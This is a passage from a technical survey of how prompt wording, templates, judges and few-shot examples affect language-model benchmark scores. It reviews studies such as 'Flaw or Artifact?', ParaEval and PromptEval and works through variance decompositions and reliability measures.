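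The main re-grading experiment comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* by Hua, Tang and colleagues. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels (letters in eight templates, numbers in four) and the requested form of reply. The templates for questions about stories varied more freely, and one imitated a game show. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

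The largest effect was on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points around an average of 90%. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%. A standard deviation of 28 points within that range is only possible if many templates scored near one end or the other, for example three at 25% and nine at 90%. So log-likelihood scoring may have worked properly with most templates and failed completely with a few.

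The paper gives Gemma 2's range under the judge as 0.17, or 17 points, and its standard deviation as 0.5 points. One of these figures must be wrong. For 12 values with a given range, the standard deviation is smallest when ten of them lie exactly halfway between the other two, and it then equals the range divided by $\sqrt{24}$. A range of 17 points therefore requires a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. A standard deviation of 0.5 points allows a range of at most about 2.4 points, so 0.17 may be a misprint for 0.017.

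Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates agreed on the order of the models. For each pair of templates, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

$K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones average 0. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the value from 1 to 0.8. The table shows averages over all pairs of templates.

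| Benchmark | Original grader | Original grader's correlation | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Log-likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | Log-likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | Log-likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| MATH | Check for equivalent expressions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
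| SimpleQA | None | None | 0.81 | 0.81 |

(For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives the original correlation as 0.40, which conflicts with its own table.)

The figures for all seven models make the rankings look steadier than they are. On ARC-Challenge, the three commercial models scored well above the four open ones. If that gap held under every template, the average correlation would be 0.75 even if the order within each group were random. A fairer comparison uses only the same four open models. The judge's scores ranked them very consistently on ARC-Challenge but only moderately consistently on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

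On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, switching to a judge also changed what the researchers were measuring. Log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities of the options, while the judge grades what the model wrote. The result therefore shows that the models' written choices were steadier than their option probabilities, not that the first method misgraded the same answers. This is good news for users of chat products, who see only the written answers. But Sclar and colleagues' layout experiment with GPT-3.5 showed that written answers aren't always steady.

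NarrativeQA and MATH provide a cleaner test, since both kinds of grader work on written answers. The NarrativeQA grader counts shared words, so it gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference is "50 years". Replacing it with a judge made the rankings much more consistent. The MATH grader uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equivalent, and replacing it made almost no difference. Rule-based grading therefore adds little inconsistency as long as the rules allow for the different forms a correct answer can take.

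Scores also varied little under the judge for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023. Their standard deviation fell from 14.1 points under the original grading to 1.8 under the judge, and the model's average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues checked the judge by having three students mark a sample of the answers by hand. For each benchmark, the sample contained one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts mostly matched the judge's, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92.

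The same marks show how often an individual answer changed between right and wrong. All 12 templates led to the same mark for 88% of the SimpleQA questions, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH, 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond. The figure for the whole sample was 73%, so the mark depended on the template for 80 of the 300 questions. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is a fair description only of the averages. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's overall accuracy hardly moved, yet its answers to seven of the 50 sampled questions changed between right and wrong.

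As with other worst-case measures, a single different mark out of 12 breaks the agreement. Some of the changes may also have causes other than wording. The MATH templates came with different solved examples, and the experiment had no repeated runs of the same prompt to show how much greedy decoding varied by itself. On NarrativeQA, the students often disagreed about what was correct. Such disagreement can't explain the result on GPQA Diamond, where the students agreed closely with each other and almost perfectly with the judge. More likely, the questions were too hard for a model of Gemma 2's size, and it made guesses that changed with the template.

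### Models that know the same things but prefer different words

The mineral question comes from an experiment on how much log-likelihood scores reflect familiar wording rather than knowledge. Janeiro and colleagues trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same 120 billion tokens of text, machine-translated for the Spanish models. The two should have learned much the same facts, but at one billion parameters the English model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy. To remove the difference in language, the researchers trained another English model on text machine-translated into Spanish and back. The model trained on the original English scored 2.3 points higher than this one on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag.

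In the ParaEval scoring method, a Claude model writes up to five alternative wordings of every option, and each option gets the score of its most probable wording. This reduced the gap between the two English models to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag, the model trained on the back-translated text moved slightly ahead.

Rewording only the correct answers can make a model seem to have more hidden knowledge than it does. It raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge from 46.9% to 61.3%, but when the researchers reworded the wrong options too, accuracy was only 48.3%. Most of the apparent gain had come from giving the right answer several chances and each wrong answer only one.

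ParaEval may favour short phrases. One wrong option, "the amount of distance traveled during motion", scored −20.8, but when shortened to "distance traveled" it scored −4.4 and beat the correct answer. In about three-quarters of the English answers that ParaEval turned from right to wrong, the winning option was shorter than the best version of the correct one. Janeiro and colleagues reply that the pattern of their results persists when they adjust for length.

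For four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, ParaEval narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish scores by only 14% to 32%. These models weren't trained on matched data, so much of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in knowledge. The experiment supports the argument in *Flaw or Artifact?* that log-likelihood scores depend on phrasing, but it reworded the options and not the templates, so it doesn't show how much template sensitivity comes from this dependence.

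### One question in four formats

The effect of larger changes to a question persists even with better grading. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases in each format. A model counted as solving a question in a format if it got at least two of the three paraphrases right. Three strong language models graded the fill-in and open answers by majority vote, and their grades agreed with human grades about 95% of the time in a sample of 200 responses.

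GLM4-9B solved 62.6% of the questions as true/false, 47.7% as multiple choice, 26.6% as open questions and 24.8% as fill-in questions. It solved 76.7% in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. The larger GLM4-32B solved 89.9% in at least one format and 26.0% in all four.

Much of the gap between 76.7% and 12.1% comes from lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random would get at least two of three true/false paraphrases right half the time, and at least two of three four-option paraphrases right about 16% of the time, so it would count as solving 58% of the questions in at least one format. Fill-in questions give a more useful comparison because guessing rarely helps. Of the questions GLM4-9B solved in that format, it also solved about half in all three other formats.

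Removing the options also makes a question harder, since the model has to recall the answer instead of recognising it in a list. The two versions of the question are therefore not equivalent in the way the prompts in the layout experiments are. Human annotators judged that only about 92% of the rewrites preserved the intended answer.

Still, grading can't account for the whole difference. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B on questions in all four formats, the share of questions it solved in every format rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. The grading was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the model. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left that share at 12.1%, although multiple-choice accuracy rose by more than five points.

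### Judges depend on their prompts too

A judge is also a language model with a prompt, so it may bring back some of the variation it is supposed to remove. *Flaw or Artifact?* provides slight evidence of this. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and 2.0 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own. For the other six models, the choice of judge made almost no difference.

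*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how wording affected 25 judges. One pair of prompts asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each with an instruction to answer yes or no. Each judge saw every item twice under each of two wordings, so the researchers could subtract disagreement between repeats of the same wording from disagreement across wordings. Rewording lowered agreement by a further 5.7 percentage points on average for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The loss for coherence fell to 7.4 points when the researchers merged the five ratings into two groups, so most of the loss came from small moves along the scale.

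None of these tasks involves comparing an answer with a reference, which is a simpler job. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested that job with a judge that rated correctness from 1 to 5 under five wordings of its instructions. On one set of questions, models changed places in the ranking in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. These results probably make judges look less reliable than they are. The ranking used only four models and 100 answers at a time, and the individual ratings on this task were among the most consistent in the study. The models may have been so close that small changes in ratings reordered them.

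The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* gave only a yes-or-no verdict, which leaves less room for such changes. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, judgments made with the standard wording matched the consensus of all five wordings 94.7% of the time for yes-or-no judgments and 44.0% of the time on longer scales. However, some of that agreement is due to chance, and the yes-or-no judges assessed qualities such as whether a reply was interesting, not whether it was correct.

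Repeated judging can make the results steadier. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems under three prompts, including one that used a yes-or-no verdict and one that used a scale from 0 to 7. When 64 judgments were averaged for each solution, the rankings from different prompts had correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Most evaluations, however, use a single judgment per answer. Repetition also may not always be enough. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts over 20 trials per question in about a quarter of cases, though the test had only ten questions.

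## Studies that divide the variation among wording, chance, question and model

Many experiments on rewording run each prompt only once, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of wording from chance. Researchers can separate the two by running several wordings of each question several times and dividing the variation in the results by source.

### How the division works

Let $Y$ be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The variance of $Y$ is its average squared distance from the mean, which equals $a(1-a)$ for a model that gets a share $a$ of its answers right. The law of total variance splits this into three parts:

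$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid q]\big)}_{\text{question}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid q,p])\big]}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid q,p)\big]}_{\text{repeated run}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $q$ is the question and $p$ is the prompt that asks it. The question part is large when the model answers some questions correctly much more often than others. The prompt part is large when the chance of a correct answer to the same question varies a lot between prompts. The run part is resampling noise.

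The table works through four invented questions and two prompts.

| Question | Chance of a right answer, prompt A | Chance of a right answer, prompt B | Question part | Prompt part | Run part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

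The total variance is 0.25, of which half comes from the questions, a quarter from the prompts and a quarter from chance. The answer to question 2 depends entirely on the prompt, and the answer to question 3 depends entirely on chance. If an experimenter ran each prompt once, the two answers to question 3 would differ half the time, and the difference would look like an effect of wording.

### Why averages hide changes

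Suppose two prompts both score 70 out of 100, but the model answers ten questions correctly only with the first prompt and ten others only with the second. The spread between the prompts' scores is zero, but the result changes for a fifth of the questions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the total variance is 0.21 and the prompt part is 0.05, so the prompts account for 24% of the variation. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the prompt depends on the question.

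Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found large interactions of this kind in GPT-4o. They asked it 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, 100 times with each prompt, at temperature zero. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". The polite version raised the success rate on one question by 61 percentage points and lowered it on another by 63. But the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in most of its runs differed by only four points between the two prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

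The swings on single questions are too large to be due to chance if the runs were independent. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is at most about 7 points, so even the largest of 198 differences due to chance would probably be below 25 points. But the runs may not have been fully independent, because requests sent close together may have met similar server traffic.

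A prompt can also change how much a model's answers vary from run to run. When Meincke and colleagues removed an instruction to reply in a set format, the share of questions GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, while the share it got right in most runs hardly changed. A grader that occasionally failed to recognize a correct answer without the set format would produce the same pattern.

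They also conclude that, by the strictest standard, GPT-4o did not significantly beat random guessing. That comparison is too harsh because it assumes that a guesser would pass 25% of the questions. A model that guessed afresh in each run would almost never answer a question correctly 100 times in a row, as GPT-4o did on about 30% of them.

### The share of wordings that work

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, made the most thorough attempt to separate wording from chance. They define a question's *accessibility* as the probability that a model answers it correctly when the wording is chosen at random from all reasonable equivalents. They estimate this as the share of tested wordings that the model answers correctly, keeping the system prompt, tools, settings and grading the same.

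From accessibility, they derive two measures for a user who tries $k$ different wordings:

$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[A_q^k\big]$$

$A_q$ is the accessibility of question $q$. Access@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the probability that all of them do. For example, a model might have accessibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 on a test with three questions. With two attempts at the second question, it has a 75% chance of at least one success and a 25% chance of two. Averaged over the test, Access@2 is (1 + 0.75 + 0) / 3, or 58.3%, and Reliable@2 is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or 41.7%. The table compares this model with one that has an accessibility of 0.5 on every question.

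| Accessibility of the three questions | Mean | Access@2 | Reliable@2 | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 50% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

The two models have the same average score. The one in the bottom row suits a programmer who can test each answer and try again, while the other is safer when nobody checks the answers.

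GPT-4.1-mini produced the wordings by rewriting each question with different sentence structures or in a different tone, such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. They then used two stronger models to check that the meaning was unchanged, and a separate program to check that the original and the rewrite implied each other. They kept questions with at least five valid wordings, which left between 106 and 902 questions per benchmark, typically with seven to ten wordings each. Between 18 and 21 models answered every wording once, with greedy decoding.

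The table gives the median across models for each measure. Because each column has its own median, the columns don't subtract exactly.

| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
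| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

The models got most SimpleQA questions wrong however the researchers phrased them, so their low figure on this benchmark doesn't mean that they were robust to rewording.

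A model's result on a benchmark question's original wording can also be misleading. On TruthfulQA, the median model's result on the original wording differed from its result on most other wordings for 15.3% of questions. On GSM8K, the median model failed some problems in their original wording but solved 64% of those in at least one other version.

These figures include some noise and probably some faulty paraphrases. When the researchers reran all the same GSM8K prompts on four models, the share of wordings answered correctly changed for between 5.5% and 11.6% of the questions. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 2.3% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If those pairs really differed in meaning and were spread evenly over the questions, about 13% of questions with six rewrites would have at least one faulty version. Not every fault would cause a wrong answer, but faults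 could account for a noticeable part of the 19.7%.

### Different wordings compared with repeated runs

A smaller experiment by Faghih and colleagues measured chance directly. Four models answered about 100 to 150 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it was more common for one answer to be right and another wrong when the two came from different wordings of a question than when they came from the same wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of questions right, so correctness had little room to vary.

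For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers to the same wording disagreed 6.6% of the time and answers to different wordings 17.2% of the time. Halving these rates gives variances, because two independent answers that are each correct with probability $s$ disagree with probability $2s(1-s)$, which is twice the variance. Chance therefore contributed 0.033, and wording and chance together contributed 0.086. That leaves 0.053 for wording, so wording caused about 62% of the variation within questions and chance about 38%. As the total variance of a right-or-wrong result can't exceed 0.25, wording accounted for at least 21% of all the variation, including that from differences in question difficulty.

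Lowering the temperature didn't remove the effect of wording. Under greedy decoding, repeated runs of the same wording disagreed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings disagreed in up to 16.4%.

Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A user who gets a wrong answer may therefore do better to rephrase the question than to resend it. A company that tests its product by repeating one prompt will overestimate how reliable it is for customers who phrase things differently.

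Faghih and colleagues also report that for 53% of pairs of models with nearly equal average accessibility, one model led on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Such splits are likely because the two measures trade off against each other. Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average, so if two models have exactly the same average, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other. With five attempts, the trade-off is less exact but still strong. The size of the gaps is better evidence. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. Only 11 of the 118 pairs had gaps of more than two points in both directions.

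Larger models were more consistent on some tasks. Over ten steps from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.0% to 94.6%. The share of problems solved under every wording rose twice as much, from 67.7% to 81.0%. Switching on reasoning had mixed effects.

### Why other studies give different shares

Published estimates of the share of variation due to the prompt range from 4% to more than half. The studies differ in what they count as chance, what they count as a rewording, and what they compare the prompt's effect with.

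In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute about half of the variance to the prompt in most of the open Llama and Qwen models they tested. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was more than 25%. They split the variance into only two parts, the question and the prompt, and ran each prompt once, so random variation in a model's answers counts toward the prompt. They describe their figures as an upper bound.

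The changes they made to the prompts also went beyond paraphrasing. They added typing errors, split and merged words, inserted emotional phrases, and padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines. For each model, they recorded the largest drop in accuracy that each group of changes caused, averaged over six benchmarks. Padding lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.9. Changes to words and spacing lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 10 points. Paraphrases lowered the accuracy of the open models by at most 1.2 points, but that of GPT-5 by 5.7. The large share for open models therefore reflects untidy input more than users rephrasing a question.

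Shares of variance are also hard to compare between models with different accuracy. Suppose rewording contributes a variance of 0.02 in each of two models, one that is right 50% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. Their total variances are 0.25 and 0.0475, so rewording's share is 8% for the weaker model and 42% for the stronger one, even though it changes their results equally often. Romanou and colleagues found that the commercial models had less variance overall, so a share above 25% may correspond to fairly few changed answers.

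The prompt caused more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA but less than half on TruthfulQA, ARC, LogiQA and MathQA. The researchers suggest that modern models know roughly the same things about the subjects in MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to the prompt. For GPQA, guesses that change with the prompt seem at least as likely an explanation, as they did for Gemma 2.

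A study of creative tasks shows how much depends on the choice of prompts. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten prompts 100 times. A program rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers fitted this equation to the average rating of each response:

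$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

The overall average is $\mu$, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of model $m$, and $\beta_p$ is the effect of prompt $p$. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ accounts for some prompts suiting some models better than others, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is the variation specific to run $r$. The equation has no term for the question because there was only one question. They fitted the same equation to the number of ideas.

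| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% (the remainder) |
| Repeated run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the 36.4% comes from differences in prompting strategy rather than from equivalent wordings. Five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as telling the model to avoid generic ideas or that it was the most creative person on the planet. A request for unusual ideas can be expected to produce more of them. Four other prompts made minor changes to the basic request, including a paraphrase and some spelling mistakes, and their originality scores were about the same as the basic request's. None of the prompts asked for a particular number of ideas, which helps explain why the prompt had so little effect on how many the model produced.

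Repeated runs accounted for a small share of the variation partly because of averaging. A typical response contained nearly 50 ideas, so chance differences between ideas largely cancelled out within each response. A user who asks for one idea would see much more variation between runs.

In *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received a table of statistics on 127 genes and had to choose the 20 most promising. In ten runs of the same prompt at temperature zero, each model returned the same genes every time. Switching to another version of the prompt changed the list for two of the three models. Riasat measured the similarity of the two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. It was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, which corresponds to 17, 3 and 20 shared genes.

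The two prompts give different instructions, although the paper presents them as equivalent. One tells the model to use both the size of a gene's effect and the strength of the statistical evidence, while the other tells it to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst would probably produce two different lists as well. Claude's perfect agreement across the prompts suggests that it ignored the change in instructions. On a related ranking task, none of the 20 genes it named in each run were in the table. The experiment does show that a model can give identical answers to a repeated prompt and still be wrong, or give a different answer when the prompt changes.

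Other researchers compare the effect of the prompt with the differences between models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as religion and abortion. Earlier researchers had used the answers to place models on a map of the world's cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad varied the system prompt in 30 ways, combining three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, and separately ran one prompt ten times. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

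$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the sum of the standard deviations of the answers across repeated runs and across prompts, and its denominator is the standard deviation between models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by 0.1.

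The count of 49 probably overstates the problem, because adding standard deviations exaggerates their combined effect. If chance and wording each have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the models differ by 1.0, the formula gives 1.2. If the two sources are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 0.85, which is below the threshold of 1.0. GPT-4o also ran at its default temperature while the researchers varied the prompts, so its figure for wording already includes some chance variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's settings could instead make the count too low. It ran at deterministic settings and scored zero for chance on every question, which is little evidence of how much it varies in normal use.

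A model might also reasonably answer a question about values differently as "a world citizen" than as "an average human being". Even so, the large effect of tone is a good reason to distrust claims about a model's culture that rely on one system prompt.

Sadrieh (2026), in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reports that the interaction between template and example accounts for 54% of per-example variability. This is a ratio of ranges, not a share of variance:

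$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template's average score}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst template for each example}}$$

In the earlier case of two prompts that both score 70 out of 100, the top gap is zero and the bottom gap is 20 points, so $\rho$ is 100%. If one template were better than the other on every example, the two gaps would be equal and $\rho$ would be zero. The 54% is an average over 11 sets of test questions and four small models, which Sadrieh had fine-tuned in several ways. On average, $\rho$ was above 70% for two kinds of task, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and judging whether one statement follows from another. It was 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly all examples.

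The ratio probably overstates the interaction somewhat. Random changes widen the gap for individual examples but mostly cancel out in the averages, which raises $\rho$. Sadrieh also scored answers by how closely their words matched a reference answer, which can inflate prompt sensitivity. The general pattern still agrees with the swings that Meincke and colleagues found in GPT-4o. In both cases, the best single prompt for the whole test would do worse than another prompt on many individual questions.

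### How many prompts and repeats a test needs

The right mix of prompts and repeats depends on what the tester wants to know. For a model's average score on a fixed set of $Q$ questions, with $P$ prompts and $R$ runs of each, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{P}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{QP}^2}{QP} + \frac{\sigma_{R}^2}{QPR}}$$

Here $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between the prompts' average scores, $\sigma_{QP}^2$ is the variance from the interaction between question and prompt, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance from resampling noise. Suppose there are 500 questions, the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, the interaction variance is 0.05 and the noise variance is 0.035. Running one prompt once gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Running that prompt ten times lowers it only to 3.2 points, while running ten prompts once each lowers it to 1.0 with the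 same number of runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* covers this kind of planning as part of generalizability theory, which testers can use to decide how many questions and raters they need.

Repeats matter more for individual questions, because a tester has to run each wording many times to find out whether wording affects the answers to one question. With ten runs of each of two wordings, the standard error of the difference in success rates can be as high as 22 percentage points.

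The number of prompts needed also varies by model. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across prompts, a tester needs 16 prompts to reduce the standard error from prompt choice to 1 point, compared with four prompts if the standard deviation is 2 points. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating this number. It treats the prompts in a test as a random sample of all prompts with the same meaning, and uses that sample to estimate the mean and variance of the scores.

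A cheaper approach is to ask each question with only a few of the prompts and predict the other results. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability from answers to only some of the questions. In its simplest form, their program, PromptEval, assumes that the probability of a right answer to question $j$ with template $i$ is

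$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the template and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the question. The program repeatedly chooses a template that it has used least so far and pairs it with one of the questions it has asked least. After it has spent its budget, it estimates every $\theta_i$ and $\beta_j$ from the results, fills in the missing marks with predicted probabilities, and averages them to get a score for each template. On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates of how scores were distributed over 100 templates for the cost of two ordinary runs, or 2% of the full test. The tester can then report the median score, or the score near the bottom of the range that a user with an unlucky prompt might get.

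PromptEval's equation has no term for interaction between template and question, so it assumes that a template that is better for one question is better for all of them. The results for GPT-4o contradict this. Errors on individual questions can cancel out in a template's average score, so the assumption does less harm there. But the method can't reliably identify the questions whose answers depend on the wording.

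Faghih and colleagues tested a simpler way to measure that dependence by asking half of a benchmark's questions in two wordings each, which takes the same number of answers as asking every question once. They drew 2,000 random samples of this kind from their data for each model and benchmark, and counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within five points of the result from the full data in at least 95% of the samples. On the four benchmarks with 600 or more questions, the estimates of average accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 were accurate for every model. On TruthfulQA, with 471 questions, the average was accurate for every model, but Access@2 and Reliable@2 were accurate for only about half of them. On MATH-500, with just 106 questions, most estimates did not meet this standard, including those of ordinary accuracy.

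Five points is a wide margin for comparing models that are often only two or three points apart. Writing and checking the second wordings also takes extra work. To separate the effect of wording from chance, the tester has to repeat at least some of the prompts unchanged, because a single run of each wording isn't enough.

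## Experiments on zero-shot and few-shot prompts

Few-shot prompting became popular with GPT-3 in 2020, and people use solved examples to raise accuracy and to get answers in a predictable form. The examples can affect how often answers are right, how often they follow the required format, and how much they vary when the rest of the prompt changes, so whether they make a model more reliable depends on which of these is measured.

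Test scores often mix a model's ability to solve a problem with its ability to follow the expected answer format. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, each preceded by one to 16 randomly chosen examples with written reasoning. Every example ended with four hash signs and the answer. They graded each solution twice, first with a program that looked for the hash signs and then by asking the model to restate its final answer as a single number.

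| Examples in the prompt | Answers the program could not read | Score from the program | Score from restated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 16.1% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The program's score was 78 points higher with 16 examples than with one, but the solutions were slightly worse. With no examples, the model solved 88.6% of the problems. Adding a written instruction about the format to a prompt with one example cut unreadable answers to 0.7%, although accuracy was only about 83%. When the examples were the model's own correct solutions, accuracy stayed close to 89.5%, so the loss of accuracy may come from imitating somebody else's style. The effect also varied by model. One example lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 72.2% for Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, but raised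 it from 67.3% to 78.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, altered the wording of test questions and measured sensitivity as the share of a model's answers that differed from its most common one. Across models and prompts, sensitivity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.88, so prompts that gave more accurate answers usually gave steadier ones too. In one exception, a prompt that supplied a relevant fact lowered the sensitivity of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on a common-sense test from 0.31 to 0.20, but also lowered its accuracy from 80.0% to 74.6%.

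### Biases that come from the examples

Early work on GPT-3 found that the examples in a prompt can push a model toward particular answers. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three biases that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021. Majority bias favours the label that appears most often in the examples, recency bias favours the labels of the last few examples, and common token bias favours words that were frequent in the training text. If a prompt shows one negative film review and then three positive ones, the first two biases make "positive" more likely for the next review, regardless of its content.

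Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The tester keeps the examples, replaces the new review with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. These probabilities, $\hat{p}$, estimate the bias. *Beyond Performance* (2024) gives the correction for a real review with label probabilities $p$ as

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(p/\hat{p})$$

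where the division is done label by label. The table works through some invented numbers.

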